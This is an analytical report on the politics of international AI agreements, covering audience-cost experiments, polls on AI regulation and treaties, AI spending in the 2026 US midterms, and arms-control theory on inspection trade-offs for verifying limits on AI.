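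An invented example shows why such a cost might be useful. Suppose a leader values giving way at 0 and fighting at −3. The leader would rather give way, and an opponent who knows this will stand firm. Now suppose the leader publicly threatens to fight, and supporters at home would impose a cost of 5 for giving way. Giving way is now worth −5, so the leader would rather fight, and the opponent has a reason to concede. The threat is also evidence that the leader is willing to fight, because an unwilling leader would hesitate to risk making it.

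A foreign government has more reason to trust a leader's promise to limit AI if voters would punish the leader for breaking it. The threat of punishment therefore helps the leader during negotiations, though it is a political danger later.

In experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz tested whether voters impose audience costs. American respondents read that one country had invaded another. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. About 33% disapproved of the president who stayed out from the start, compared with 49% for the one who made an empty threat. The US did nothing in both stories, so the 16-point difference was due to the threat. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility or general incompetence.

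This result doesn't show how much the penalty would affect a leader's decision. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the penalty with the political damage from going to war. A president might accept 16 points of disapproval for backing down if going to war would be even more unpopular. Similarly, a president who came to think an AI agreement was harming the country would weigh the consequences of leaving against those of staying.

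The 16 points may also combine two different objections. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, found that some people punish a leader for being inconsistent, while others dislike the threat of force itself. An experiment on AI agreements would have a similar problem if it compared a president who signed an agreement and broke it with one who never signed, because it would mix disapproval of signing with disapproval of breaking the agreement.

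A more basic objection is that audience costs seldom matter outside surveys. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for crises since 1945 in which audience costs had influenced events, and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoid clear commitments. They warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these are, which makes it easier to back down. An older study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no threats that created a commitment the leader didn't already have.

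Snyder and Borghard also argued that voters care much more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where voters did seem to punish an empty threat, they had usually wanted a hard line all along. For example, when Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda on the Nile in 1898, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising correspondence with the French. The British public was already furious with France, and hardliners in the cabinet were pushing Salisbury to stand firm, so the pressure on him not to back down did not come only from having made his position public.

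Defenders of the theory reply that historians should rarely see this punishment, because leaders who fear it avoid threats they might have to abandon. Snyder and Borghard thought this went too far, since some leaders do back down and historians can examine the results. They also suspected that a survey draws attention to a broken threat in a way that ordinary news coverage does not. Their evidence suggests that leaders can often keep people from noticing inconsistency, or give them a good excuse for it, but it doesn't refute Tomz's finding that people dislike inconsistency when they notice it.

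Snyder and Borghard cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank sharply when the president could point to new information that justified backing down. AI changes so quickly that a leader could nearly always point to a new capability, a new danger or a suspicious result from a rival's laboratory. This justification would be more convincing if the commitment were a declaration in favour of "responsible" AI, which is much easier to reinterpret than a treaty with a numerical limit on the size of training runs.

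Snyder and Borghard limited their study to threats, but an arms or AI agreement is mostly a promise to refrain from something. *Backing Out or Backing In? Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that voters who value consistency should also punish a leader for breaking that kind of promise. Experiments on trade and climate are closer to the case of an international agreement.

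Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies*, asked whether people object to a broken trade agreement or just to the trade policy that breaks it. People with firm views on trade mostly judged the policy by those views. Learning that it violated an agreement had more effect on people without firm views. On this evidence, committed opponents of an AI agreement would not mind a president breaking it, and committed supporters would be angry about the policy even without a promise. The promise would matter most to people without firm views. There may be many of them on a technical subject, but they are also the least likely to follow it.

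In the climate experiments in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019), Americans were much more supportive of policies to control emissions in scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the agreement lets each country set its own non-binding goals. A leader who signs even a voluntary AI agreement might therefore find it easier to pass domestic rules afterwards.

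Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, found that when other countries shamed the United States over the Paris climate agreement, Americans became more supportive of complying. Shaming was more effective against a government that had kept part of its promise than against one that had kept all or none of it. A partly compliant government could reduce the damage by answering its critics. These results show a political incentive to keep a promise, but they mainly measure support for a policy and don't show how many voters would turn against a leader who dropped it.

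### Refusing a deal, and how officials change minds

Fewer experiments test how voters react when leaders refuse to join an agreement. The most useful ones concern the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the possession of nuclear weapons and which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017. The US government has opposed the treaty from the start, although most Americans tend to like the idea.

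People who know little about an international agreement often take their view from politicians or officials. Political scientists call the positions they hear from these sources elite cues, or partisan cues when they come from a party's leaders. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) measured the effect of such cues in an August 2019 survey of 1,219 Americans. One group was simply asked whether the United States should join the treaty. Three other groups first read an argument against it that US officials had used, and a fifth read that people like them opposed it.

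| What respondents read | Change in support for joining, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 |
| The country needs nuclear weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 |
| People like you oppose the treaty | −10.4 |
| The treaty would undermine the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 |

Each estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the top two means little. The argument about weak verification worked best on Democrats, and the argument about security worked best on Republicans. Opponents of an AI agreement could easily use both arguments, which would worry anyone trying to win approval for one. The arguments had little effect on respondents' views of nuclear weapons in general, so people could still dislike the weapons while turning against this treaty.

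In *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis on the original data and got the same results. Counting people who only leaned towards a party as independents reduced the effect of the message about "people like you" to 8.0 points and left the other effects almost unchanged. They also found that 72% of women and 58% of men wanted to join when given no argument. The security argument reduced support by about 28 points among women but by only 7 or 8 among men. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons had not planned a comparison by sex, so a new survey would need to confirm these differences.

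A reanalysis can find mistakes, but it cannot show whether people would answer the same way today. In their reply, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Herzog, Baron and Gibbons wondered how the results would look after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats.

The same researchers ran a parallel experiment in Japan and got a different result. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports that 75% of respondents who read no argument wanted Japan to join. Support stayed between 72% and 75% whichever argument people read, including a warning that the treaty might undermine the American nuclear umbrella over Japan. The survey began on 9 August 2019, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, which may have made opinion firmer than usual. But Japanese people would be expected to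 have more settled views on nuclear weapons than Americans at any time of year.

Public opinion on AI treaties is probably closer to the American case. Few people have had decades to form a view on limits to training runs, and no country has experienced an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Officials who opposed an agreement could therefore reduce support for it quite easily, and those who backed one might increase it. However, the American experiment tested only one-sided criticism. In a real debate, people would hear both sides and might follow whichever party they already preferred.

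Japan's government kept refusing to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) despite the treaty's popularity. APLN's *Grappling with the TPNW*, a commentary from a network of Asia-Pacific arms control specialists, describes a summer 2021 poll in which 71% of the public favoured joining, but only 28% of members of parliament did. *Mixed Message*, an essay on the Japanese website Nippon.com, notes that Japan didn't even send an observer to the treaty members' meeting in March 2025. The government may have lost votes by refusing, but too few to change its policy, even in the country where the treaty's supporters had the strongest case.

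### What this means for a leader considering an AI agreement

The experiments suggest that a dove who signs an AI agreement with a rival faces the greatest risk, especially if the deal appears to give up a lead. A hawk would face less risk and might gain support if the rival visibly cooperated, although compliance with limits on AI may be hard to see. Breaking the agreement later would probably annoy some voters, but leaders would have good excuses. Refusing to sign looks safest, at least while the public has no strong opinion and officials can offer plausible reasons.

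The percentages are not election forecasts, because everyone in a survey experiment reads about the agreement and then immediately rates the leader with nothing else to consider. Real voters may never hear of the agreement, or may hear of it three years before they vote. They also know the leader's party, what has happened to prices and who the alternative is.

Suppose an AI agreement drew as little notice as New START, which 16% of Americans heard a lot about. By a rough estimate, if only those people reacted, and did so as strongly as the respondents in the Arctic experiment, disapproval across the whole electorate would rise by almost 6 points for a dove and about 2 points for a hawk. Many of these new disapprovers would have voted against the leader anyway. If a quarter of them were supporters who now stayed at home, the dove would lose the votes of about 1.4% of the electorate and the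 hawk about 0.5%.

If 60% of people had heard a lot about the agreement, the same assumptions would give losses of about 5% for the dove and 2% for the hawk. Either loss could decide a close election. The risk depends heavily on salience, meaning how much an issue counts when people decide how to vote, and a vignette cannot measure that. It depends just as much on the guess that a quarter of the people who newly disapprove would not vote, and the experiments provide no evidence for that guess.

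People other than voters can also remove a leader. Snyder and Borghard treat the Suez crisis of 1956 as a case in which a democracy backed down after a clear ultimatum and its public did not punish the leader. Yet Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, resigned without an election in January 1957, two months after agreeing to a ceasefire. He cited ill health, but he had also lost the confidence of many colleagues.

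## What voters say about AI agreements, and how AI counted in the 2026 US midterms

The experiments on how voters judge leaders did not cover AI, but pollsters have asked about it directly. By wide margins, Americans say they want AI development to slow down and stricter rules for it, and most like the idea of working with other countries. It is much less clear that they would vote for a leader who delivered any of this. The November 2026 midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term, were the first national US elections in which AI was a prominent campaign subject.

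### Speed, safety and China

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than half of respondents thought slowing AI development would be good, and nearly three in four thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, about another September poll, was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

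President Trump has argued against slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. The public seems less worried about that than he is. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

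From 3 to 7 April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and protecting the American lead over China. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, as Swartz reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more of them favoured stricter rules than opposed them. The firm found much the same in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive. Most voters in that survey also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI development.

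An agreement with China could be more or less popular with voters than the rules in the Change Research question. It would bind Chinese companies as well as American ones, but a voter who would accept a smaller lead in return for safer products might still object to a deal that required some trust in China.

Wording strongly affects the results of these polls. The AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), includes three questions with a choice between two approaches to the most advanced systems. The options included a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

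| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

A politician who wanted an international pause could truthfully say that 63% of voters chose a ban, and an opponent could just as truthfully cite 21%. People seem to want some control over AI and to be flexible about what kind. The descriptions probably also helped the standards option, which was described as stopping people from using AI to make biological weapons, while the option without regulation left users with all responsibility for illegal activity.

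### Treaties and international oversight

The closest thing to a poll on a real AI treaty is about lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. In a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation between 30 July and 7 August 2025, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning these weapons, down from 81% in March 2024 (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The 2025 survey had a margin of error of 3 points. If the earlier one was about as precise, the fall is probably real, though small. The use of autonomous drones in Ukraine may have made such weapons look more useful, but this can't be confirmed from the survey.

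Respondents read a briefing and the best arguments on each side before they answered. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that a ban might give enemies an advantage. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, so many people must have found both sides convincing. In the nuclear ban experiment, by contrast, people who read only criticism of the treaty became much less supportive. The Maryland result suggests that a treaty can keep the support of a large majority when people also hear the arguments for it. But no comparison group answered without reading the arguments, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds.

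Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) supported the proposal almost equally. It was fairly demanding because it put a United Nations agency in charge of monitoring and enforcement, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The US government has nevertheless opposed a ban and has been developing autonomous weapons since 2023.

A treaty on frontier AI might be less popular than one on autonomous weapons, because most people can picture a machine that kills on its own more easily than a limit on training runs. Even within military AI, opinion varies a lot with the use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses, ranging from a system that studies satellite images of supply routes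 to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as humans had less control. The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular in every country.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as dangerous were more supportive of its military use, other things being equal, although the researchers had expected them to oppose it. These people may think their own country can't do without a technology that dangerous. The survey had no questions about treaties, but the result suggests that fear of AI won't necessarily lead to support for restraint and could equally lead to support for an arms race.

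The AI Policy Institute asked about international coordination more broadly, and 55% were in favour and 26% against. But of the fifteen measures on which the institute compared the parties, coordination was the least popular among both Democrats (55%) and Republicans (49%). In that comparison, the institute described the measure as coordinating with allies on standards, and voters presumably find working with Britain or Japan much easier to accept than working with China. In the same poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls to keep AI technology from adversaries.

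### Whom Americans would trust with advanced AI

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) looked more closely at how rivalry with China relates to support for international oversight. The three work at RAND, an American research organisation, and presented the study at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025, using a standing panel weighted to match the population.

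On a ten-point scale, 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI that high. When asked how important it was for a responsible entity to oversee the most capable systems, 78% answered six or higher and 48% gave the maximum.

The survey then asked about increasingly capable AI systems and "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" People could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. Among those who picked an actual arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Most of them therefore did not want the US government to be in sole charge, even though the public strongly wanted the United States to lead.

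However, the most common single answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpreted this to mean that respondents had no opinion, although some may have distrusted everyone on the list. Either way, many Americans had no preferred arrangement, which leaves them open to persuasion.

A statistical model in the study related people's attitudes to their answers, holding age, sex, income and their other attitudes constant. Based on its coefficients, a person who rated the importance of oversight five points higher had almost three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". A person whose concern about China was five points higher had about twice the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", but was no more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

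These are correlations, so they don't prove that talking about China would change anyone's answer. They do suggest that supporters of an international agreement might campaign by emphasizing the danger of unsupervised AI, and opponents by emphasizing China.

The question is also a limited guide to opinion on treaties. It was about who should run advanced AI, which sounds more like a shared laboratory than an agreement between rivals to restrict their own laboratories. Respondents could easily have taken "multinational partnership" to mean a group of allies, and someone who trusts such a group might still oppose a deal between the United States and China.

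### Which features make an agreement popular

Most polls describe one policy and ask whether people like it. If 70% support a UN-led treaty with inspections, nobody can tell whether they like the UN, the inspections or both. A conjoint experiment separates these effects by randomly varying several features at once. Respondents choose between two proposals, then repeat this with new pairs.

Suppose, in an invented example, that either the UN or the United States leads an agreement, and that the agreement either includes inspections or doesn't. There are four possible versions, and respondents choose each of them this often when it appears:

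| | Inspections | No inspections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN leads | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| United States leads | 48% | 40% | 44% |
| Average | 54% | 46% | 50% |

The averages are called marginal means. Here, UN leadership makes a proposal 12 points more likely to win than American leadership, and inspections make it 8 points more likely than no inspections. The 56% doesn't measure public approval of a UN-led agreement, because someone who dislikes both proposals still has to choose one, so researchers often ask people to rate each proposal as well.

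In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv ran a conjoint experiment on proposed international AI agreements. They surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Each proposal had between 40 and 160 participating countries, out of 195. The UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together led the drafting. Enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent, and the subject ranged from user data and misinformation to autonomous weapons.

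The number of participants mattered most, and people preferred agreements with more of them. Respondents across the six countries also favoured UN leadership and some means of enforcement. Proposals to protect user data did especially well, even though the same respondents most often named weapons and job losses as their worries about AI. Gallego and colleagues suggested that people may expect international rules to work better for privacy.

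A deal between the United States and China would lack two of these attractions, because it would have few participants and no neutral leader. But the smallest agreement in the experiment had 40 countries, so the results can't show how people would react to a deal between two. A national leader might be able to make a bilateral deal more popular by taking it to the UN afterwards and inviting other countries to join. Governments face a conflict over enforcement, because the strict checks that voters seem to like are what security officials are most likely to resist.

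A newer conjoint experiment suggests that making a proposal international adds little to its appeal in the two countries that matter most. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents considered proposals for AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms set the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally.

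Across all seven countries, favouring safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 points, while having international rather than national rules raised it by only about 3. These gaps somewhat understate people's preferences, because the two proposals in a pair matched on any given feature about 43% of the time. With a rough correction for this, the estimated share choosing safety when the two proposals differed on that feature is about 61%, and the share choosing international rules when they differed on that one is only about 53%.

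Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, so the small majority for international rules came from the other five countries. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where opinion tends to follow a country's competitive position. Across the whole sample, respondents preferred international rules more strongly for AI in warfare than for AI at work or in policing.

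Across the seven countries, even the less popular options had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so these results don't show that Americans or Chinese would reject international rules. But an American president probably can't expect much extra credit for making AI rules international. The president would do better to present an agreement as a way of keeping people safe, which Americans strongly preferred to promoting innovation.

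### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI. Opponents of development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments.

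Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others banned all data centres, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Opponents complained about noise and about electricity, water and land use. Some people were also uneasy about AI more broadly. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that people in his focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance.

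The result is lopsided, but it comes from places where the issue was already contentious enough to reach the ballot. A town that wanted the jobs and tax revenue would have had less reason to hold a vote. Opposition did extend beyond these towns, since 71% of Ohioans in an October poll by Bowling Green State University favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. But some of it may depend on how AI is regulated. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% preferred a ban on local data centres when the alternative had no rules specific to AI, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety standards and job protections.

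Neither the ballot measures nor the races for Congress were votes on an international agreement. A person can vote against a data centre because of the noise and have no view on treaties, or even want it built in another state so that the country stays ahead of China.

### How few votes turned on AI

In Cygnal's polling after the election, only 1% of voters said AI had driven their vote, making it the least common answer. Yet when asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

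Associated Press' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies* (2026) blamed inflation for Republicans' heavy losses, based on a survey of voters in all 50 states. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) used the same survey and emphasised that most voters were tired of Trump.

The 1% figure may be too low. Questions like Cygnal's usually allow only one answer, so they miss voters' second and third concerns. Someone who blamed data centres for a higher electricity bill might well have answered "prices". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger about data centres with helping Democrats to win. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, made data centres central to his campaign and called his Republican opponent the "face" of data centres. But Republicans were losing all over the country that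 year, so Brown's victory is weak evidence of how many votes the issue moved.

Politicians did act as if the issue might move some votes. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, said that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, and neither result can be attributed to data centres. But incumbents evidently adjust to an issue before there is proof that it decides elections.

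The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the data centre votes. Opinion could quickly split by party if a president signed an agreement, because people would then have partisan cues to follow. Trump's role in negotiating a deal might make a Democrat who wants AI to slow down suspicious of it and a Republican who wants to beat China more willing to trust it.

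### What the companies and their opponents bought

Much of the money in these elections came through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two rival networks.

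Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. It wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them.

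Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards, started a few months later as a counterweight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Around $21 million of that was spent for or against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running for the Democratic nomination in a New York congressional district. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Although Public First spent almost twice as much, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten Bores, but the nomination did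 not go to an ally of the industry.

After that, the industry became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, by Sledge's count. The largest sum spent on such a race was the $4.8 million that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

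Party seems to have mattered more than the candidates' views on AI. In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost, including those backed by the side that wanted stronger safeguards. The results therefore don't by themselves show that voters rejected the industry's position on regulation.

Win rates can also mislead in the other direction. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which claimed to have supported the winner in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general election money into safe seats. Such spending probably doesn't change who is elected, but it may make the winners more willing to listen. White argues that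 much of the crypto groups' influence came from legislators' fear of them, and that fear should now be weaker.

Legislators' fear of groups like Leading the Future may matter more to an international agreement than the groups' record with voters. A group that can't swing a general election may still be able to make a few senators worry about their next primary, and a treaty can fail by a few votes. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, but its domestic aims don't show whether it would oppose a treaty. It might fight international limits as more regulation, or it might favor international standards that replaced a patchwork of national ones. A treaty's opponents might also face spending from the other side, since Public First was willing to outspend Leading the Future in New York.

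### Why a popular agreement may earn few votes

A leader gains votes from an agreement only if some people who like it would otherwise have voted for someone else or stayed at home. Among 1,000 voters who feel as the AI Policy Institute's respondents did about international coordination, 550 would be in favour and 260 against. If the issue changed the vote of 1% of each group, the leader would gain five or six votes and lose two or three. The net gain would be about three votes in a thousand, which is too small to matter in most elections.

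Now suppose that opponents care more, so that the agreement changes the votes of 3% of them but only 0.5% of supporters. For every thousand voters, the leader gains fewer than three votes and loses almost eight, a net loss of about five, even though the agreement still has twice as many supporters as opponents. With this balance of opinion, a leader starts to lose votes overall once opponents are a little more than twice as likely as supporters to change their vote because of the agreement.

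All of these percentages of changed votes are assumptions. The 1% is roughly Cygnal's figure, but that figure covered AI as a whole, and most of those voters were probably thinking about jobs or data centres, not foreign policy. The share whose vote would depend on an international agreement could be smaller.

Opponents have some advantages in a contest like this. A company facing an inspection regime knows what it stands to lose and can afford advertisements saying so, while supporters gain only a somewhat smaller chance of a disaster that may never happen. If most voters pay as little attention as they did to New START, the senators deciding on an agreement will hear mainly from those who feel strongly. This inattention also protects a leader who refuses to sign. Voters were unhappy in 2026 with the government that opposed a popular treaty on autonomous weapons, but mainly because of prices.

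This may not last. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. That would not necessarily increase support for an agreement, because voters angry about electricity bills or redundancies may see nothing in it for them. A leader could tell these voters that international limits on the largest training runs would mean fewer giant data centres at home. Voters might not believe this, as companies also need data centres to run models already trained.

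## Why inspecting AI raises fears of leaked secrets

An agreement that limits AI would probably need inspections, because neither side would trust the other's account of what happens inside its data centres. The accusation that inspectors would take the country's secrets home has a serious basis in arms control theory.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully account for why states spend so much on weapons when they could agree to limit them and keep the money. A state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in, but inspectors see other things too. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

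An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected state won't try it. They must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. Where spying and satellites can't do the job alone, Coe and Vaynman proved that a deal is possible if and only if

p_min ≤ p_max

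Here p is the chance of catching a state that cheats, p_min is the lowest chance that deters cheating, and p_max is the highest chance that is still safe for the inspected state.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how a deal can become impossible. Country B has promised country A not to train AI systems above a certain size. If B cheats, it gains 6 if A doesn't notice and loses 4 if A finds out. If p is the chance that A finds out, B's expected gain from cheating is 6(1 − p) − 4p, or 6 − 10p, which falls to zero when p is 60%. A gains 3 by keeping the agreement. If A instead abandons it and exploits what its inspectors have learned, A gains 10p, because inspections that catch more cheating also reveal more. A will therefore keep the agreement only if p is 30% or lower, which is too low to deter B from cheating.

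| Chance of catching cheating | B's expected gain from cheating | A's gain from exploiting what it learns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2 | B cheats |
| 30% | 3 | 3 | B cheats |
| 45% | 1.5 | 4.5 | B cheats, and A exploits |
| 60% | 0 | 6 | A exploits |
| 80% | −2 | 8 | A exploits |

No level of inspection works, although both countries might prefer an honest agreement to a race. Either of two changes would make a deal possible. If B lost 14 instead of 4 when caught, a 30% chance of detection would be just enough to deter it. Alternatively, the two sides could find a way of inspecting that reveals less. If A could gain only 4p from what it learned, inspections with up to a 75% chance of detection would be safe for B, and a deal would be possible between 60% and 75%.

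Coe and Vaynman also found that if inspections reveal nothing except cheating, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the two sides can keep raising the chance of detection without making either side less secure. On this view, the main obstacle to an AI agreement is the other information inspectors would learn by accident.

Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. Without those inspections, the United States could not be sure that the programmes had ended, and in 2003 it invaded. Iraq also had intentions to hide, since it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. But the case still shows how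 hard it is for outsiders to tell a government protecting its secrets from one that is cheating.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

Some technologies make this trade-off harsher than others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look at a widely used technology will reveal a lot about other things.

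| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: hardly any agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Military and civilian AI systems may look identical until someone reads their code, and states will refuse to show code that could expose other weapons or commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges", and suggest rules about how states behave instead of what they possess. Under such rules, however, other states can respond only after the damage is done.

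Their conclusion fits a ban on particular military uses well, but it is too strong for some other kinds of AI agreement. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, would apply whatever the model was for, so inspectors would not have to tell a military model from a civilian one. They would have to measure how much computing a data centre had done and check that nobody had hidden another one. The second quality would still cause trouble, because one data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and from other kinds of computing, to make monitoring easier. This would also expose fewer unrelated secrets to inspectors.

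Politics also affects how much inspection states will accept. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. In this account, states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, while states with a history of informal understandings settle for light monitoring. The United States and China seem closer to the first group. If so, an agreement between them would need intensive verification, which is the hardest kind to defend at home.

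### What checks on AI could expose

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how inspections might work. It describes six largely independent methods: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. It lists model weights, algorithms and training data among the industry's most sensitive information. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model.

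The last column below is only a rough judgement, because how much a rival would gain depends on what the inspectors check and how far behind the rival is.

| What inspectors check | What they could expose | Likely value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | The site and size of data centres | Low commercially, but useful for planning sabotage or an attack |
| How much computing a site does | The timing and scale of training runs | Moderate, as a warning of when a new model is due |
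| Training code and data | Methods that get better results from the same chips | High |
| Model weights | The model itself | Very high |
| Results of safety tests | What a model can do, and how its safeguards fail | High, above all for intelligence agencies |

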